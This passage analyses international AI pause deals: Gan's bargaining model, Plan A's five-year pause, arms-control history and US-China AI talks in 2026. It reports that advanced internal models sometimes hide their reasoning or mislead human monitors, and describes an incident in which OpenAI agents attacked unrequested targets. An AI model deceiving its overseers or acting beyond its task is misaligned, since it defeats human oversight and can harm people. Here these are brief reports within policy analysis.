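Evaluators could report test results without giving a laggard the model. But to convince the laggard of a danger, they may need to let the laggard's own experts watch the tests or choose some of them. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Experts from a rival country might believe this if they could reproduce it, but would have little reason to accept a company's summary. Closer access would be more convincing but would increase the risk of copying.

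Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. A delay like this gives up some progress, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much, or whether the company had other reasons to wait. The delay would be more convincing if evaluators could confirm what had stopped and what was still running.

A conditional offer protects the leader, because the leader does not have to stop unless the laggard does. For the same reason, the leader risks little by making the offer, so the offer is weak evidence that the leader is worried. Conditional offers can also lead to a standoff if each side promises to stop only after the other does.

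The leader could instead pause for one month and resume unless the laggard had matched it by then. In the six-month example from Gan's simple model, an unmatched one-month pause would shrink the capability gap by about 16%. If the leader then returned to full speed, it would recover half of that loss in about five months. The loss is real but recoverable, and the laggard could see whether the leader was willing to go first before deciding whether to pause too.

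## How long a signed agreement can hold

Signing a restraint deal does not remove the temptation to keep advancing in secret. The main part of Gan's paper examines how long two countries that have agreed to pause would both want to keep the agreement. That depends on the response window, the time a country has to respond to a secret advance (a breakout) before the advance gives its rival a decisive advantage. In the model this window shrinks during the pause even if both sides comply.

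### The four payoffs

The model covers one round of decisions, at a date when the two countries review the deal. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the laggard accepts or refuses. If it refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then either pauses or secretly keeps developing. If inspectors discover secret development in time, the other country can resume the race or stay paused.

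Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. The two share control equally under a deal or in a race, while a successful breakout gives one country all of it. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do.

| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
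|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Resuming the race is worth 1.0 to a country that discovers a breakout, and waiting is worth 0.6, so the country's threat to resume is credible. Gan chose all these values for illustration and knows of no evidence for the values of survival and control.

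### How much monitoring a deal needs

Let *m* be the average number of times per month that monitoring would expose a secret program, and let *w* be the response window in months. If discoveries come at random, a breakout stays hidden for the whole window with probability e^(−*mw*). It then pays 3.2, and otherwise it pays 1.0. A country does at least as well by complying if

2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − e^(−*mw*)).

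Both sides of the comparison leave out the cost of monitoring, because a country pays it whether or not it complies. Subtracting 1.0 from each side gives 1.5 ≥ 2.2e^(−*mw*), so the deal needs

*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* ≈ 0.383/*w*.

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and the deal is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept more than *m* = 1.5/27 ≈ 0.0556. The required level, 0.383/*w*, stays within this limit only if the window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

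At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so *m* has to be only 0.032. Inspectors would then take 31 months on average to find a secret program, and would find it in time in just 32% of cases. That is enough to deter a breakout because a country loses 1.5 if caught in time and gains only 0.7 otherwise.

A government may be uncomfortable with a deal under which 68% of breakouts would succeed. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what the deal is worth. The lower level of monitoring deters cheating only if the rival weighs its chances as the model assumes. A reckless government, or one that overestimated its ability to hide, might cheat anyway and would probably get away with it.

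Even with enough monitoring, the deal might fail. If each country expects the other to cheat, both do better by cheating, so racing remains an equilibrium. A deal can hold when the conditions are met, but they don't guarantee that it will.

### The clock

The deal stops research on more capable AI, but both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's calibration, a secret program that starts a year into the pause has twice the research capacity of one that starts at the beginning. The capability gap is the same on both dates, so the laggard needs less time to close it if it starts later.

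| Months into the pause | Laggard's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of the deal after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter a breakout outweighs the deal's benefits. Monitoring could still deter a breakout at month 24, but both countries would prefer a race worth 1.0 to a monitored deal worth 0.70.

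In Powell's model, a deal fails because the balance of power visibly shifts. Here the visible gap stays the same, while each side's ability to break out grows. This weakens the earlier case for freezing the lead, which assumed a freeze would preserve both sides' fallbacks. If the countries freeze their models but keep accumulating chips, the laggard's threat to break out becomes more serious, and it may be able to use that threat to demand better terms at the next review.

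The model rests on the strong assumption that the leader loses its position once a secret program overtakes its frozen AI models. In a simulation with this calibration, if the laggard breaks out at the start and the leader waits for the full 36-month pause, the laggard does overtake the leader. But the leader then restarts and still finishes first, at month 39.6, because once the laggard is ahead, it has nobody left to copy. How soon the laggard overtakes therefore matters most if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack its rival's systems.

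The leader's own breakout could be more dangerous because the leader starts ahead. Gan assumes that the laggard always has 12 months to respond to such a breakout. If growing compute shortens that window too, the deal can hold only until month 12.4, instead of month 18.9.

### What moves the date

| Change from the main example | Last month in which the deal can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
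| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Resuming the race takes one month | 14.8 |
| Resuming the race takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months, instead of every six | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Diffusion supplies 61% of the laggard's initial progress, instead of 81% | 8.0 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% | 2.5 |
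| Diffusion supplies none | Never |
| Leader would take 55% of control in a race, instead of 50% | 10.8 |
| Leader would take 60% | 2.9 |

The cost of monitoring has one of the largest effects and is among the numbers with the least evidence behind them. The length of the race hardly matters, since doubling an unrestrained race from 18 months to 36 would move the date only from 18.9 to 19.1.

Each month that the leader needs to restart its program shortens the deal by about four months. A government that had to consult allies, pass a law or reassemble a research team could easily need two months.

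Matched safety research makes the deal more valuable. In the main example, the laggard's safety knowledge grows at half the leader's rate. If the deal requires the laggard to match the leader, the simulated risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause falls from 2.3% to 1.6%, a 32% cut. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the payoffs, lowering it to 6.8%. This raises the deal's value from 2.5 to 2.6, so a breakout is less tempting and both sides will pay more for monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and the catch-up time reaches it at month 25.5.

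That gain of nearly seven months may be too high, because it assumes the 10% risk falls by 32%, or 3.2 percentage points, while the simulated cut is only 0.7 points. Each point off the risk adds about two months, so a 0.7-point cut would extend the deal by about a month and a half.

A laggard with more chips shortens the deal because it catches up sooner. If it has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and no deal can start unless monitoring becomes cheaper. If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window is 3.45 months and a deal becomes possible. A leader that exported chips in exchange for restraint would therefore shorten the agreement.

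Unequal shares matter because Gan assumes that a deal preserves the shares each side would have had in a race. A laggard that expects 45% of control gains 1.44 from such a deal instead of 1.5, while a successful breakout would still give it everything. In the running bargaining example, the leader's share of a race is 70%, which is so large that no deal of this kind could hold. The laggard would not respond to a breakout by the leader, because it would get 0.52 by resuming the race and 0.6 by waiting.

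Better terms for the laggard can make a deal last longer. Suppose the leader would take 55% in a race and promises the laggard 0.06 at the end of the pause, provided neither side has broken out. Each side then gains 1.5 from the deal. In the model, this small transfer moves the last date the deal can hold from month 10.8 to about month 15. A leader that uses a large lead to get the best possible terms may get a deal the laggard soon has reason to break.

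### When a deal comes too early

The risks in the payoff table are much lower than those in Gan's simulations of the same race. If both countries race from the start, the simulated chance of catastrophe is 80%. A mutual pause of 12 months cuts it to 27%, 24 months to 7%, and 36 months to 2.3%. These figures assume that the first country to finish the race ends the danger from the other's program. If the other program runs to completion anyway, a 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79%.

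A more dangerous race makes a deal more valuable, but it also undermines the threat that enforces the deal, which is that a country will resume racing if its rival breaks out. If a race carries an 80% risk of disaster, the half share of control that the country recovers by resuming falls in value from 2 to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Resuming also adds at least 0.6 in development costs, so the country would rather wait. Its rival knows this, so even perfect monitoring would not deter it from breaking out.

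With the other payoffs unchanged, resuming can be worthwhile only if the risk of a race is below 70%. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers that risk, and the threat to resume becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, the response window is too short for monitoring at the baseline cost. The deal therefore can't hold when the two sides first sign it, and can hold for only about four months once the threat is credible.

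Gan also considers a much safer race, with a 28% risk. The threat to resume racing is then credible immediately, but the deal adds so little that it can hold only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

The opening date depends on the assumption that racing is the only possible response to a breakout. A government that refused to rejoin a very dangerous race might still be willing to cut off trade or sabotage the data centers involved. If the rival expected such a penalty, the threat could deter a breakout from the first day. The more dangerous both sides believe the race is, the more a deal needs these penalties.

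### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is the most detailed proposal for a deal of this type. It recommends, rather than predicts, that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project does not think people can prevent superintelligence, but thinks they can slow its arrival until the world is ready.

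In the scenario, the two countries make the deal in 2029. AI keeps improving for several years under a ceiling that they raise together, and development pauses when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. *Introducing Plan A* explains how the deal would work even if the countries don't trust each other. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records. The planners estimate that they could account for 98.5% of existing chips.

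A 60-month pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example, but the two are hard to compare directly. Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, and the model ends when AI surpasses human scientists, which is roughly where Plan A's pause begins. Gan also assumes that a country breaks out with its whole research program, whereas a secret program under Plan A could use only the chips that inspectors had missed.

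A program with 1.5% of a country's chips would do its own research at about 12% of the normal speed. In the six-month example used earlier, it would need about 26 months to catch a frozen leader instead of 12. The real time could be longer, because in that example having fewer chips doesn't slow the laggard's copying. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that a hidden program would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

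With most chips under inspection, a country that wants to move fast has to break the deal openly. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's co-authors, argues that compute accumulated during a slowdown would make a renewed race faster and more dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that countries could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before.

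The proposed remedy is to destroy the new chips if the deal breaks down. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, close to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could expect to defend its sites, so each would have a reason to destroy them as it left to keep the rival from seizing them. Both would then be left with smaller protected stocks of chips, in proportion to the balance before the deal. If this worked, an open breakdown would return both sides to something like month 0 of Gan's clock. But each government would have to destroy an enormous investment during a crisis and trust the other to do the same.

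The planners want the deal to succeed, but they expect it to be fragile and rate political breakdown as a bigger danger than a covert project. The essay cites a co-author's estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. At a constant yearly rate, that is 29% over a five-year pause. The essay's own estimate of the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on course to, is around 20%.

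The history of arms control fits that ranking. *Introducing Plan A* cites New START, a nuclear treaty that was suspended in 2023 over tensions around Ukraine and expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. A new American president withdrew from the Iran deal. Gan's model holds each country's values fixed, so it leaves out changes of government and quarrels over other issues. A long response window would not protect a deal from either.

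### What inspectors learn

In Gan's example, monitoring takes up 57% of the deal's value even at the start. That looks far too high if money is the only cost. 80,000 Hours reports that the initial hardware for verifying Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center. If monitoring cost a tenth of what Gan assumes, the critical window would be about three weeks. The time a country needs to respond would then matter more than the price of inspections.

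*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) makes the reverse assumption, that inspections cost nothing to run but expose secrets the other side can use in a war or an arms race. A deal has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting country would gain by attacking or arming. If inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But no level of inspection satisfies both countries when inspections expose too many other secrets.

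Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, so it had little to hide from weapons inspectors. But the office that concealed those programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Inspections that could have proved Iraq's compliance would also have shown the United States how to reach him. Iraq obstructed the inspections, American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, and the two countries went to war in 2003.

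How long an agreement can hold also depends on how much outsiders can see without help. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They made no such agreement on aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes. In the 1930s the British government resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how badly prepared Britain was.

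AI is more like aircraft than battleships in this respect. Satellites can find a large data center, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Finding out requires inspections that could also reveal the leader's methods. In the simple six-month example, if inspections doubled the rate at which the laggard learned from the leader, its catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about 8. That drop of about four months is larger than the one a year of compute growth causes in Gan's fuller version.

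This harm to the leader benefits the laggard, so it can't simply be counted as another drawback of monitoring. It makes the deal worse for the inspected country and makes a race more attractive to the inspecting country.

The Plan A essay gives rough estimates for three levels of openness. Publishing all training code and algorithms would give the outside world about 90% of the information relevant to safety decisions, but 38% of capability progress would leak to covert projects. Isolating a group of auditors who could release only agreed findings would reduce the leak to 24% and the available information to 40%. Near-total secrecy would reduce the leak to 7% but give outsiders almost none of that information. Plan A favors publication and accepts that rivals will catch up. A leader that wants to keep its lead would choose more secrecy and get weaker assurance.

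Better instruments can ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspecting any Soviet missile site at any time, then realized that they could not accept the same inspections at home. According to Coe and Vaynman, the two sides later settled on narrower access for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. At one production plant, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. An AI equivalent would confirm what kind of work a chip was doing without exposing the code. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that suitable devices would take one to two years to develop, so they are not ready for a deal signed now.

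### Terms that change with the clock

A fixed standard for catching cheaters becomes too weak as the pause goes on. Suppose the deal requires inspectors to find any breakout within a year, which is just about enough at the start. A laggard that breaks out at month 12 can catch up in 8.61 months, so inspectors who took ten months to find it would meet the standard but be too late. A better deal would tighten the standard on a schedule. In Gan's example, monitoring at month 18 has to be about 70% more intensive than at the start.

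The two sides could also agree to shorter, renewable pauses. A laggard that needs 12 months to catch up cannot overtake the leader during an 11-month pause, even if it cheats undetected. But catch-up time keeps falling, so each renewal would have to be shorter. After a first pause of just under 12 months, the second could last about 8.6 months and the third about 6.5. At every renewal, inspectors would have to confirm that nobody had used the previous pause to get a head start. Either side could also reopen the terms at each renewal, which brings back the commitment problem.

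Limiting compute directly slows the shrinking of the response window. If compute doubled every 12 months during the pause instead of every six, the window in the main example would still exceed 6.89 months at month 37, after the 36-month pause had ended.

Plan A needs a harder test because its openness lets rivals catch up before the pause. Once countries are level, any breakout puts one ahead immediately, so the relevant measure is how long it takes to build a decisive lead. Gan considers a case where building that lead takes as much progress as the first 12 months of an unrestrained race, and finds that the deal can hold until month 12.4. The other dates below come from the same formula, with different values for compute growth and the cost of monitoring.

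| Last month in which a deal between equals can hold | Monitoring at Gan's cost | Monitoring at half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compute doubles every 6 months | 12 | 26 |
| Compute doubles every 12 months | 28 | 54 |

With both changes, the deal would hold for nearly all of a five-year pause. Neither is enough alone.

The Plan A scenario already includes tradable limits on compute, which hold economic growth to one doubling a year. But the essay argues against a halt on adding chips, on the grounds that chips are easier to guard than ideas and that safer ways of building AI may need more of them. Slower growth in compute would also mean fewer benefits from AI in the meantime, which could make the deal harder to defend at home.

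Chips that can run existing models but cannot train new ones would relieve some of this pressure. 80,000 Hours lists kits for converting chips in this way among the tools engineers could start developing now. If inspectors could be sure that nobody could reverse the conversion, both countries could keep expanding AI services without adding as much to their capacity for a breakout.

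## Four cases of leaders offering or withholding restraint

The United States was the leader in all four cases below. It offered restraint over battleships in 1921 and over atomic energy in 1946, and withheld it over multiple-warhead missiles around 1970. In 2026 it has talked to China about AI without offering to slow down.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In the summer of 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, about nine of them, and nobody knew how long the monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime research, had written in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

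Proposals to share control of atomic energy predated the bomb. The physicist Niels Bohr took his fears of a postwar arms race to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt that August (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). Neither acted on them. Americans drafted four more proposals before Bernard Baruch presented the official US plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. He told the delegates they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). By then the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had led the Soviet Union to speed up its own program.

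Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous step of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had, but only once the controls were working. Baruch had started from a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by J. Robert Oppenheimer and other experts. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, that report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch added punishments that no great power could veto.

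The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded within days by proposing the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out the controls.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. If the American plan had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. A halfway collapse of the Soviet plan would have left the United States without its bombs and unable to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Baruch in effect offered a freeze that kept the leader ahead until the last stage, and a laggard that expects to catch up has reason to refuse that.

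The commission approved the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts that negotiations continued until the Soviet atomic test in 1949 and that the commission ended in 1952.

Better terms might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe consider its failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two countries had conflicting interests around the world and expected very different things from an agreement, and mistrust between them had been growing since early 1945. The American government had lost hope in international control by mid-1946, about when Baruch made the offer. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded in the 1970s that neither country was prepared to take the risks the other required.

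The main rival explanation is that Stalin would have refused whenever the offer came. He had ordered an all-out bomb program in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet program, thinks Stalin would still have wanted a bomb of his own even if Roosevelt had told him about the American one during the war. But Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians have done relatively little work on the Soviet side of the talks, so that part of the story is less certain than the American part.

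Diffusion ended the monopoly sooner than many Americans expected. Spies in the American project, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Soviet leaders therefore knew more than the Americans did about how fast the lead was shrinking. A laggard in that position can wait while the leader still thinks it has plenty of time.

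### Multiple-warhead missiles, 1969–1972

*The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study of the plan's failure in 1946, came out soon after the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in 1972. The committee hoped it would help the negotiators in the next round, SALT II. One of their hardest problems was a weapon that SALT I had left unrestricted.

A MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle) allows one missile to carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States first tested MIRVs in 1968 and began deploying them in 1970, before the Soviet Union had tested any.

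However, the American lead in the number of missiles was almost gone. The United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles in 1969. The Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) describes a White House memo with an estimate of 900 Soviet launchers in 1968 and a forecast of 1,100 to 1,500 by 1970. President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, hoped MIRVs would make up the difference, and Kissinger later called them "our counterweight to the growing Soviet numbers."

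In Vienna in 1970, the United States proposed banning the testing and deployment of MIRVs, with on-site inspections, and the Soviet Union proposed banning their production and deployment while allowing testing. The American terms would have stopped the Soviet Union before its first test, when the United States had been testing for nearly two years. The Soviet terms would have let the Soviet Union catch up in testing, and a production ban would have been very hard to verify. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a research institute, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that hard-liners in both capitals designed this exchange to avoid negotiating a ban.

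The agreement on offensive weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years, at a time when the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in launchers. It did not limit MIRVs, in which the United States was ahead. The *Special SALT Brief* (1972), an American briefing paper from that month, presents these terms as an advantage because they interrupted Soviet programs without affecting American ones.

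The advantage did not last. The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them within about two years. Although the United States had invented MIRVs, they eventually helped the Soviet Union because its missiles were larger. The largest could carry up to ten warheads, so 200 of them could aim two warheads at each of the 1,000 American Minuteman missiles. The Department of Defense's official history describes this as a real threat, because a couple of hundred accurate missiles could have destroyed the Minuteman force in a surprise attack.

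In December 1974, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought more carefully in 1969 and 1970 about what MIRVs would lead to, according to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009). By then, the best limit he had been able to negotiate was 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each side.

Historians disagree about whether Nixon and Kissinger misjudged the timing. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a study of the decision, concludes that they bet on MIRVs to restore American superiority and misjudged how fast the Soviet Union would develop its own MIRVs. Krepon thinks everyone important expected the Soviet Union to follow and warhead numbers to soar, but preferred that to a ban because they wanted to be free to build MIRVs and aim them at Soviet missiles. If he is right, a better forecast of how long the American lead would last would not have changed the decision.

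They also had advice in favor of a ban. In March 1970, *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970), a State Department memo, argued that banning MIRVs and keeping missile defenses very low would best serve American security. A presidential advisory committee concluded that the United States could monitor a ban on flight tests without on-site inspections. The chance to trade the lead for a ban was shrinking because the United States was about to deploy its MIRVs and the Soviet Union had less and less reason to give up its own tests.

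William Hyland, a close associate of Kissinger, called the refusal the key decision of SALT I, but he doubted that a ban was achievable. Nixon would have had to force both a MIRV ban and sharp limits on missile defenses through the Pentagon, and then persuade the Soviet Union to agree. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of the negotiator Paul Nitze, offers another explanation, unrelated to the lead. Nixon and Kissinger wanted an arms agreement as part of their effort to improve relations with the Soviet Union, and they cared little about its details.

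### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty is the only one of the four cases in which a laggard agreed to stay behind. In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Britain still had the largest fleet, but the United States had the greatest capacity to build and had 15 capital ships under construction. If it finished them, its fleet would overtake Britain's by the mid-1920s.

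The American lead was in future ships, so it depended on Congress paying for them. After the First World War, many members of Congress wanted to cut naval spending, and Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, doubted they would fund the whole program. He could therefore offer to scrap ships the United States might never have finished. Japan could not count on Congress to stop the program. It was already spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy, and its chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, believed it could not win a building race against a much richer country.

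Hughes made his offer in his opening speech to the conference on November 12, 1921, and named the ships to be scrapped. The United States would scrap 30 capital ships, including all 15 under construction, if Britain and Japan scrapped 36 between them. He also proposed that nobody build new ones for ten years. Five countries signed a treaty the following February. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted smaller fleets.

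Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Tokyo would settle for 60% if he held firm. In return for accepting 60%, Japan kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted it to scrap, and the three powers promised not to add fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Without a strong base in the Philippines or Guam, the larger American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan.

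This was a freeze with compensation, and battleships suited it because everyone could see whether a country had scrapped one. A new battleship took about three years to build, and leaving the treaty required two years' notice, so rivals would have had a long time to respond. Hughes also asked all sides to make cuts under one schedule, whereas Baruch later wanted the Soviet Union to accept inspections before the United States gave up its bombs.

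The limits on capital ships held until the end of 1936, but countries competed instead by building large cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not restrict. An agreement signed in London in 1930 limited those too. Anger at that agreement motivated the attack on Prime Minister Hamaguchi. In 1934 Japan demanded equality with Britain and the United States. They refused, and that December Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. From January 1937 it was free to build as it liked.

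A shrinking lead explains why the treaty began better than it explains why the treaty ended. Hughes traded away his building program while Japan still had to take it seriously. If Congress had refused to fund the program for a few years, it could have become worthless as a threat. By 1934 the United States had let its navy fall below the treaty limits, which strengthened Japan's position. But American industry was still far larger than Japan's, and the United States greatly outbuilt Japan once it tried, so Japan had not caught up in the capacity to build ships, which was what mattered in 1921.

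Politics could instead explain both. In 1921 the governments wanted to save money after a ruinous war, and the same conference also replaced Britain's alliance with Japan and dealt with disputes over China. By 1934 the Japanese army had seized Manchuria, and officers who opposed naval limits had pushed out many of those who supported them, so Japan might have left a treaty with any ratio short of equality.

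### The United States and China, 2026

Estimates of the American lead in AI in late 2026 range from about three to seven months, and the lags measured over the past year show no clear trend. Anthropic told American policymakers in its *2028* paper that their main task was to avoid squandering their advantage, while Chinese commentators tend to describe the United States as already losing its lead.

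The best-known American proposal for restraint came from a company rather than the government. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to improve AI more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

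His plan has three steps, which do not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
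3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research. He also thinks coordinated pacing would not make the United States lose its lead. In his second essay, in November, he summarized the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

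*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk expressed similar views. But the Chinese experts Qi interviewed saw the American debate as a sign of weakness. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, said that a leader wants everyone else to slow down when staying ahead gets harder, and predicted that no company would really slow down. Another expert, Li Yong, called the risk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. The article cited Stanford's figure of a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models as evidence that the anxiety about staying ahead was well founded.

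The Global Times had political reasons to read the proposal this way, and its experts do not speak for the Chinese government. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, was less specific, saying that fear-mongering and vicious competition would only hamper efforts to govern AI. Similar suspicions predate Amodei's essay. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

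The logic of bargaining also makes the suspicion reasonable. Amodei's September proposal came with calls for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would both slow China in particular. Such terms, like an offer to freeze the lead, are poor evidence that the leader is frightened. Giving outside evaluators access is better evidence, because it opens Anthropic itself to scrutiny without slowing China.

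The US government did not take the proposal to China. Before Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged the two countries to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, though it did not expect a treaty. On the day of the summit, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted President Trump as saying he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. At the White House, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

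During the visit, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls it AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel or what each side would have to disclose. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

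In October the two sides discussed making AI cooperation an outcome of the next summit, in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out what that would mean. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue would cover ways of testing advanced models, along with the alert channel. It included no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) shows.

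On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US government tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. In Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi favored at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that he would not allow strong regulation of AI, a position that Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts with Xi's call for AI to remain under human control.

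The most concrete result concerned military use. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

None of the steps the two governments had announced by early December 2026 limits frontier AI development. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The chip controls remain in dispute.

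The US government has not offered China a restraint deal, so China has not refused one. Trump's opposition to regulating AI could explain the lack of an offer, whether the US lead is growing or shrinking. He has opposed regulation at home as well as abroad, and he appears to see much less danger in AI than Amodei does. On that view, a deal adds little, so he would have no reason to offer one at any date.

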